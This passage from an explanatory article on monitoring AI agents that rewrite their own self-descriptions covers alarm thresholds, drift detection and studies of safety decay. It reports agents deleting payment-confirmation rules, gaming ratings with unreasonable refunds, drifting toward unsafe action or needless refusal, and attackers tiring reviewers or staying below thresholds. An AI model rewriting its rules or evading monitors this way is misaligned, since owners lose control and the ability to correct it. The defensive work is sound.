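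Doctors have had this problem for longer. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians whose software reminded them about things like vaccines and screening. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of new kinds of reminder did not decline over time, so the problem seems to be volume and repetition more than how long a reminder has been in use. The study was observational, but it gives an owner a reason not to send the same alarm about the same line twice, as a script would if it kept restoring SOUL.md while the agent kept rewriting it.

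But dismissing an alarm is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians dismissed between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of medication alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of those dismissals appropriate.

False alarms can also leave a permanent gap in the detector, because security analysts often respond to them by adding an exception to the rule that raised them. Dhananjeyan and U traced nine years of changes to a public collection of such rules and found 1,642 additions of exceptions but only 304 removals. They estimate that 86.7 per cent of exceptions are still in force after three years. Of the exceptions based on file paths, 64.1 per cent would apply to any program given the right filename. An owner who tells a detector to ignore changes under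 the heading "Tone" creates a similar opening, because the agent can put a rule about payments there.

Detectors that learn from the owner's responses can develop the same gaps on their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. A user who marked Nautilus Compass's alarms as wrong without reading them would gradually turn the detector off.

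### When an alarm is worth raising

These costs have to be weighed against the cost of a miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general rule for this kind of decision. Let *p* be the probability that an edit is unwanted, and treat correct decisions as free. The expected cost of raising an alarm is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of staying silent is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a bad edit. An alarm is worth raising if silence would cost more, which is when

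*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

For a hobby assistant that suggests recipes and keeps a reading list, if a false alarm costs the owner £1 of time and a bad edit causes £4 of annoyance, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. For an agent that can move money, if a false alarm still costs £1 but a bad edit costs £500 on average, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent.

The table applies these invented costs to 100 edits, 2 of them bad. It assumes that an owner who receives an alarm always makes the right decision.

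| Policy | Hobby assistant | Agent that can move money |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | £8 | £1,000 |
| Quieter detector | £8 | £278 |
| Noisier detector | £13 | £197 |
| Alarm at every edit | £98 | £98 |

The hobbyist would do better with no detector than with the noisier one, because only 12 per cent of its alarms are real and the hobbyist's threshold is 20 per cent. With the quieter detector, the hobbyist roughly breaks even. The owner of the payment agent should read every edit, because even an edit that the noisier detector has passed has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being bad, which is twice that owner's threshold.

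That advice depends on the owner reading well. If the owner catches only a share *r* of the bad edits they see, an alarm prevents less harm, and C_miss in the formula becomes *r* × C_miss. If *r* is 13.6 per cent, as it was for Anthropic's testers, the threshold for the payment agent rises from 0.2 to about 1.4 per cent. Reading every edit would then cost £962, barely less than having no alarms, and using the noisier detector would cost £901. This owner would gain far more from reading more carefully than from a better detector.

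An agent can also have more than one threshold. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the possible loss grows with the size of the payment. Similarly, the owner of a payment agent could use a threshold of 0.2 per cent for lines about payments and 20 per cent for lines about tone. New lines, such as the invented one about the team inbox, should get the lower threshold until someone has read them.

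### Responses that make a false alarm cheaper

An owner can also lower C_false by choosing what happens when the detector flags an edit.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How long a bad edit stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing until someone reads the log | Until someone reads the log |
| Daily digest | A few seconds of reading | Up to a day, or longer if the owner skips it |
| Hold the edit | The agent works without it until the owner decides | No time, unless the owner approves it |
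| Restore automatically | The agent loses the edit unless the owner reinstates it | Until the next check |
| Cheap check, then a costly one | Some extra computation | Depends on the response after the second check |

Holding an edit usually does less harm than reversing it, because the new text is still there when the owner reads it. Most edits to a self-description can wait a day, though Hazel_OC's security edits may have been too urgent for that.

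Logs and digests work better if the software ranks the entries, because analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method that scores a security alert higher if it is rare or if several different alerts affect the same machine within a short period. Across eight datasets, the method's average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

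An owner could rank edits in a similar way, moving a change to a payment rule up the list if the agent also saved a new bank account that day. No one has tried this method on self-descriptions. It suits attacks that leave several traces, but a single planted sentence might leave only one.

The best figures are for a quick check followed by a slower one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, a second pass reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

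If those rates held for 100 edits with 2 bad ones, the first pass alone would raise about 10 alarms, 18 per cent of them real, while the two together would raise about 2 alarms, 81 per cent of them real. But the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. The classifier also doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, which Anthropic leaves to version control. Nobody knows yet whether a judge of self-description edits could reach a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent.

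In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If an owner asks an agent to sound less corporate, a judge could make the same mistake and let the agent delete its rule about confirming payments.

When this classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and takes none of the user's time. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent could revise a rejected edit to its self-description in the same way, with a limit on retries.

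Medicine offers limited support for staged responses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that only single-site studies have shown tiered alerts to be feasible.

### Many alarms or few

Accepting many alarms is easiest to justify for the self-description, because the file is short and its edits are in plain language, so checking one takes a minute or two. If the agent can do serious harm, an owner can reasonably accept dozens of false alarms for every bad edit caught. People who approve most things may still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

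The case for few alarms is that people turn off tools that annoy them. OpenAI let its code-reviewing agent miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, reasoning that users bypass a defence that raises too many. Claude Code's users behave in much the same way. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have either turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

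*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of reviews and then gets worse with each one. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39 per cent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 22 per cent when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72 per cent. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it doesn't show that real ones do. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous enough to need a person's decision, so the best share to review could be much lower where bad edits are rare.

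The two cases differ in how well attention lasts. In the payment example, an owner who reads all 100 edits has to catch at least 90 per cent of the bad ones to do better than an owner who reads only the noisier detector's 13 alarms with full attention. That seems achievable for 100 edits over six months, but much less likely for the thousands of edits a year that an agent might make to its memory. The owner would do better to log those and read only the highest-ranked.

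An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer approved a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones 40 per cent of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review. When the system sent only about a quarter of them, the malicious action never got through until the attacker added roughly 100 harmless actions. Someone who can plant text in an agent's files could similarly prompt dozens of trivial edits before the harmful one. The owner can limit this by having the software hold any unusual burst of edits and show it as one combined diff against the baseline.

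## Whether slow value drift can be flagged reliably

A burst of edits shows up in a log, but slow drift can add up to a large change over months through steps that are each too small to raise an alarm. Some researchers think owners can catch it by measuring the right things often enough. Others think an agent left to change itself is bound to get worse.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose software scores how readily an agent acts without asking, from 0 (it always asks) to 1 (it never asks), and raises an alarm when a single edit changes the score by more than 0.05. If every edit adds 0.02, the alarm never goes off, and after 20 edits the score has risen by 0.40.

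Comparing each version with the approved original catches this at the third edit, when the total reaches 0.06. But edits the owner likes also add to the total. An agent that gradually learns which purchases its owner is happy for it to make alone will also pass 0.05, and the alarm will then go off at every check until the owner approves a new baseline.

Small edits can add up to a large embedding distance even when they move the text in unrelated directions. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which grows roughly with the square of the angle between two embeddings. Two steps of 0.02 in the same direction therefore put a text about 0.08 from the original, and three such steps in unrelated directions put it almost 0.06 away. Given enough ordinary edits, an alarm set at 0.05 is almost sure to go off, so the owner learns little when it does.

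To reduce these alarms, an owner might compare each version with the average of the last few instead, but this hides drift as well as growth. If every edit adds *d* and the software averages the *m* versions before the current one, the gap it measures is always *d*(*m* + 1)/2. With steps of 0.02 and three versions, the gap stays at 0.04 and triggers no alarm. Averaging five versions raises the gap to 0.06 and triggers an alarm, but steps of 0.015 would then give 0.045 and pass. With any window, an agent that changes slowly enough can drift any distance unnoticed.

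### Adding up the small steps

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for movement that keeps going in one direction. Engineers have long used it to monitor quality in factories. The software keeps a running total S, which it updates after each edit *t*:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the change in the score, k is an allowance for ordinary movement, and h is the threshold. With k = 0.01 and h = 0.10, an edit that raises the score by 0.02 adds 0.01 to the total. The total reaches the threshold after ten such edits and passes it on the eleventh. The table shows when each method would first raise an alarm.

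| Pattern of edits | Each edit alone (above 0.05) | Against the original (above 0.05) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 every time | Never | 3rd edit | 11th edit |
| +0.02, then −0.02, repeating | Never | Never | Never |
| +0.008 every time | Never | 7th edit | Never |
| One jump of 0.12 | At once | At once | At once |

The fixed baseline measures how far the agent has moved, while CUSUM measures how persistently it is moving. When a period of growth ends, CUSUM's total falls back towards zero, whereas an alarm tied to the original text stays on. However, drift slower than k never adds to the total, so an owner who uses CUSUM should still compare the file with the original occasionally. CUSUM also raises alarms for welcome change. If the owner is glad that the agent is becoming more independent by 0.02 per edit, the alarm still goes off at the eleventh edit.

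CUSUM also needs a score with a direction. Embedding distance is never negative, so edits of 0.02 that went back and forth would all count as positive, and the alarm would go off every eleven edits even if the description had not drifted overall.

Resetting the total at zero stops an agent from building up credit through earlier good conduct. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, studied this in agents that reuse stored answers after the facts behind them have changed. Many such systems count successes and failures without a reset. If a stored answer's accuracy falls from 95 to 75 per cent, one common counting rule has at least a 50 per cent chance of never dropping the answer, and another has at least an 89 per cent chance.

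Giving passes and failures equal weight slows detection even with a reset. Suppose the share of probes in which an agent forgets to ask its owner rises from 5 to 25 per cent. If each failure scores +1 and each pass −1, the average score per probe is still −0.5 after the change, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If each failure scores +7 instead, the average rises from −0.6 before the change to +1.0 after it, and the total climbs. Zhou and colleagues calculate that these weights detect such a change in 41 uses, with one false alarm in about 160,000. Equal weights take almost six times as long.

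In tests on questions about edited facts, the equal-vote counters left about half of the outdated memories in use at the end, while a weighted CUSUM left 2 per cent. The tests favoured the method, though, because every question had a correct answer to check against and each fact changed in a single step.

### How long detection takes

There is a limit to how quickly any test of this kind can respond. Zhou and colleagues credit it to a 1971 paper by Lorden:

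delay ≈ ln(A) / I

A is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the information one observation gives about the change. For normally distributed scores, I is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. *Trivium* (Chang, 2026) uses the same expression for the information in a single probe.

If the agent's average score shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, I is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the delay is 6.9/0.02, or about 345 observations. An agent that edits its file 12 times a month, a little less often than Hazel_OC did, would take over two years to make that many edits. Fifty independent probes a day would produce that many observations in a week.

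The formula is exact only in the limit as false alarms become extremely rare, and at ordinary settings it overestimates the delay. For the change from 5 to 25 per cent, it gives 53 uses, while Zhou and colleagues calculated 41. The error is larger for a shift as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Treating the running total as a continuous random walk gives a delay of about 110 observations, which is nine months of edits or just over two days of probes. By either estimate, detecting the shift from the edit log would take much too long.

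Making false alarms rarer adds little to the delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of A. At 50 probes a day, one false alarm per 1,000 probes is one every 20 days. By the formula, cutting that to one a year adds about three days to the delay.

Detecting drift takes much longer when the owner monitors more values. The one-week estimate applies only if all 50 daily probes test the same value. If the owner spreads them over 30 values, each value gets fewer than two probes a day, and collecting 345 observations of any one value takes nearly seven months.

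These figures also assume that observations are independent and that their distribution changes once, suddenly and permanently. An agent's conduct may not meet these assumptions. Its edits aren't independent, since each starts from the text that the last one left. The same odd phrase may skew all fifty runs of a probe. Slow drift also accumulates over time, so for the first weeks the shift is much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations and each probe provides very little evidence of it.

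A test of averages can miss a change. When the spread of outcomes changed in one of Chang's simulated streams, a detector that used squared errors caught it, but a signal based on the average error stayed at its normal rate. Similarly, an agent could become reckless with some clients and timid with others while consulting its owner as often overall as before.

### What long runs have measured

How well any of this works depends on the shape that drift takes, and the measurements so far show several.

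Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, followed one agent running on Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps. The agent worked through harmless web tasks, saving lessons from each and retrieving them later. The model's weights never changed. The researchers periodically gave the agent separate safety tests. The attack success rate, the share of tests in which the agent behaved unsafely, rose from about 52 per cent to over 55 per cent and never returned to its starting level.

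That rise of three points is small. The benchmark has 657 web tests, so if the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two such rates would be about 2.8 points. The first and last readings alone would be weak evidence of a real rise. The readings in between strengthen the evidence, since none of them fell back to the starting rate, but they all come from one model. In the terms used above, three points is a shift of 0.06 standard deviations, so the owner would learn only about a tenth as much from each probe as in the example.

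In shorter runs with seven models, by contrast, attack success jumped early and then stayed high. On one set of browser tests, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 37 to 51 per cent. To check whether longer prompts caused the rise, Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved lessons with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38 per cent. This control matters because apparent drift can be an artefact. *Measuring What Persists* found that repetitive filler explained its agent's changing answers.

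Each saved lesson was harmless on its own, but all of them were about how to complete tasks, and the agent became more likely to act when it should have refused. When the researchers also let it save examples of refusing, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agent began to refuse harmless tasks.

Many owners would let a new agent settle in for a few weeks before recording how it normally behaves. If most of the decline happens in those weeks, the baseline will include it, and later comparisons won't detect it.

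Slow drift is often imagined as steady compounding. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calculates that losing 1 per cent of safety compliance per generation adds up to a loss of about 40 per cent after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395). This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the loss never slows and nobody corrects it. It still illustrates how much a fixed baseline helps, since an alarm set at a 5 per cent total loss would go off at the sixth generation.

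In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's safety can decline gradually or collapse suddenly. They use "misevolution" to mean that an agent's self-improvement goes wrong without an attacker. In one experiment, two Qwen2.5 models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding problems they had generated, and their safety scores, measured every ten steps, declined gradually. In another, a customer-service agent with a growing memory dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. Its answers to ten test queries stayed safe until round 60, when they abruptly became unsafe.

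Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. This may explain the drift, because the agent afterwards treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one reported run and ten queries, and the researchers inferred the cause from the logs. Removing the memory of that refund and repeating the queries would be a good test of this explanation.

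If the explanation is right, the collapse did not happen in small steps, so adding up small changes would not have caught it. Reading the new memory might not have helped much either, since a note that a customer was pleased with a refund looks worth remembering. Regular probes would have caught the collapse at the next round of testing.

Finding the change may also be easier than undoing it. A coding agent in the same study refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4 per cent after three rounds of saving strategies from its own work. Shao and colleagues then told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, which raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 per cent.

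Drift within a conversation may stop by itself. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model's answers diverged from those of a reference model and found that the gap levelled off instead of growing with every turn. It describes the gap D with the equation

D_(t+1) = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g is a systematic push that depends on the size of the gap, η is random variation within fixed limits, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. Suppose the push is 0.02 − 0.2D. It widens a small gap and narrows a large one, so the gap settles at 0.10. A reminder worth 0.01 each turn would bring it down to 0.05.

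This is less reassuring for an agent that edits its own self-description. A gap can settle at a harmful level, as attack success seems to have done in the shorter runs by Zhao and colleagues. *Drift No More?* attributes part of the pull back towards normal to instructions that are still in the model's context. An agent that rewrites those instructions changes the behaviour it is pulled back towards.

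### The argument that safety must decay

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the pessimists' strongest claim. It argues that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, stay cut off from the outside world and remain safe all at once.

They represent safety as an ideal probability distribution over everything the agents might write. A system is isolated if its next state depends only on its current state, with no fresh information about that ideal. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that the information an isolated system retains about the ideal can never increase from one round to the next.

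The agents train on a limited number of their own outputs, so rare behaviour can be missing from the sample. If a careful kind of response makes up 1 in 1,000 outputs and the agents train on 1,000 of them, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37). Nothing in that round of training preserves the behaviour. Wang and colleagues assume that it then becomes rarer still, in which case the agents lose it after enough rounds.

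This explains well how a system could decay, but it doesn't prove that every such system must, because a quantity that can never increase may still stay the same. The main theorem assumes that some safe behaviour has already become rare, and the conclusion drawn from it is that isolated systems "typically" degrade, although the paper's title says "always".

The experiments support the theory but are not conclusive. Wang and colleagues ran two small societies of agents on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the society that retrained its models, the average harmfulness of answers to adversarial requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the society that only accumulated memories, resistance to attack declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster. Both societies were isolated, and the study had no third society that received outside correction, so the results can't show that isolation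 caused the decline.

The paper also treats Moltbook as a closed society that confirms the theory, although people could post there too.

An owner's persistent agent isn't isolated, because each correction from the owner and each comparison with the original text brings in outside information. Editing a SOUL.md also involves no training, though an agent does something roughly similar when it condenses its old notes into new ones. It could easily leave out a rule about an emergency that never came up.

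Wang and colleagues' remedies include checking the agents against the original model every so many rounds, rolling them back if they have moved too far, and having people review a sample of their output. Their argument is better read as a warning about unchecked agents than as a reason to think checking is hopeless.

### The case that owners can catch it

The optimists' best evidence is that an owner who keeps the original files can start a copy of the agent as it was on its first day, give it the same probes as the current agent, and compare the two. Both copies run on the same model, and the same judge scores them on the same afternoon, so a change in the model or the judge can't explain a difference. The comparison covers changes to memory as well as to the self-description, provided the original copy starts without the memories the agent has saved since.

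However, comparing the two copies cannot reveal a shift caused by a change of model. If the provider has replaced the model in the meantime, both copies run on the new one, so the shift affects them equally. To detect it, the owner needs stored results from the old model.

The larger difficulty is knowing what to probe. Fifty probes a day on whether an agent asks before paying will reveal even a modest change in that habit within days, but nothing about its other values. Spreading the probes across 30 values could mean taking seven months to detect a change. So drift looks detectable in anything the owner has named in advance, but catching other drift will mostly depend on somebody reading the file.

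Researchers have only begun to test whether slow value drift can be flagged reliably. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. SEABench now fills part of that gap, but its agents update themselves over only five tasks before the safety tests begin. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 683 papers, found little evidence on what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair.

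Even the 800-step run is weak evidence about an agent that has worked for one person for a year. A proper test would record an ordinary agent's edits for that long, probe it daily, and ask its owner to judge each change. Until someone runs such a test, the data won't support confident claims on either side.

### Asking the owner again

All of these methods detect change, but only the owner can say whether the change is unwanted. Task success can't settle that question. The refund that pleased a customer was a success by the only measure the service agent had. Chen and colleagues point out that an update can prove useful without having permission for wider use. They also separate the question of whether an update is safe from the question of whether many such choices add up to drift, which an alarm on each edit treats as one. An owner could honestly approve every update and still dislike their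 combined effect.

With periodic re-approval, the owner answers the second question directly. Every three months, for example, the owner reads the whole current self-description beside the original and decides whether to keep it. At 12 edits a month, the owner makes one comparison instead of 36 and doesn't see edits that cancelled each other out. However slow the drift, someone looks at the total change at least every three months. An owner whose agent can move money, and who wants an alarm even when the probability of unwanted drift is low, might do this monthly.

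The software should compare each new self-description with the first approved version as well as the most recent one. Otherwise, the owner could approve modest changes every quarter and, after two years, have an agent that follows rules the owner would have refused at the start. Keeping both comparisons is easy, and they serve different purposes, as the recent one shows what is new and the original one shows the total change. After each approval, the software can reset the CUSUM total to zero, but it should keep the original text.

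Memory can also change the agent's behaviour, so the owner should check some of its decisions, ideally by giving the same probes to the current agent and to the copy saved on its first day, then comparing the answers. Hiding which version gave each answer would make it harder to favour the familiar one.

The owner's standards may shift too. Someone who has worked with a blunt, decisive agent for a year may come to find bluntness normal. Sometimes the owner has really changed their mind, as they are entitled to do. A shop owner who wanted to approve every refund in January may have good reason by December to let the agent handle small ones. But the agent may have caused the shift by making its own habits familiar, in which case the owner's approval is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

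An owner can check for this by judging a fixed set of cases before the agent has had any influence. One case might be an agent that pays a £300 invoice from a new supplier without asking. The owner records a verdict and a reason for each case, then judges the same cases again at every re-approval before looking at the earlier verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the owner's standard has moved. The recorded reasons help the owner decide whether something in the business has changed or they have got used to the agent.
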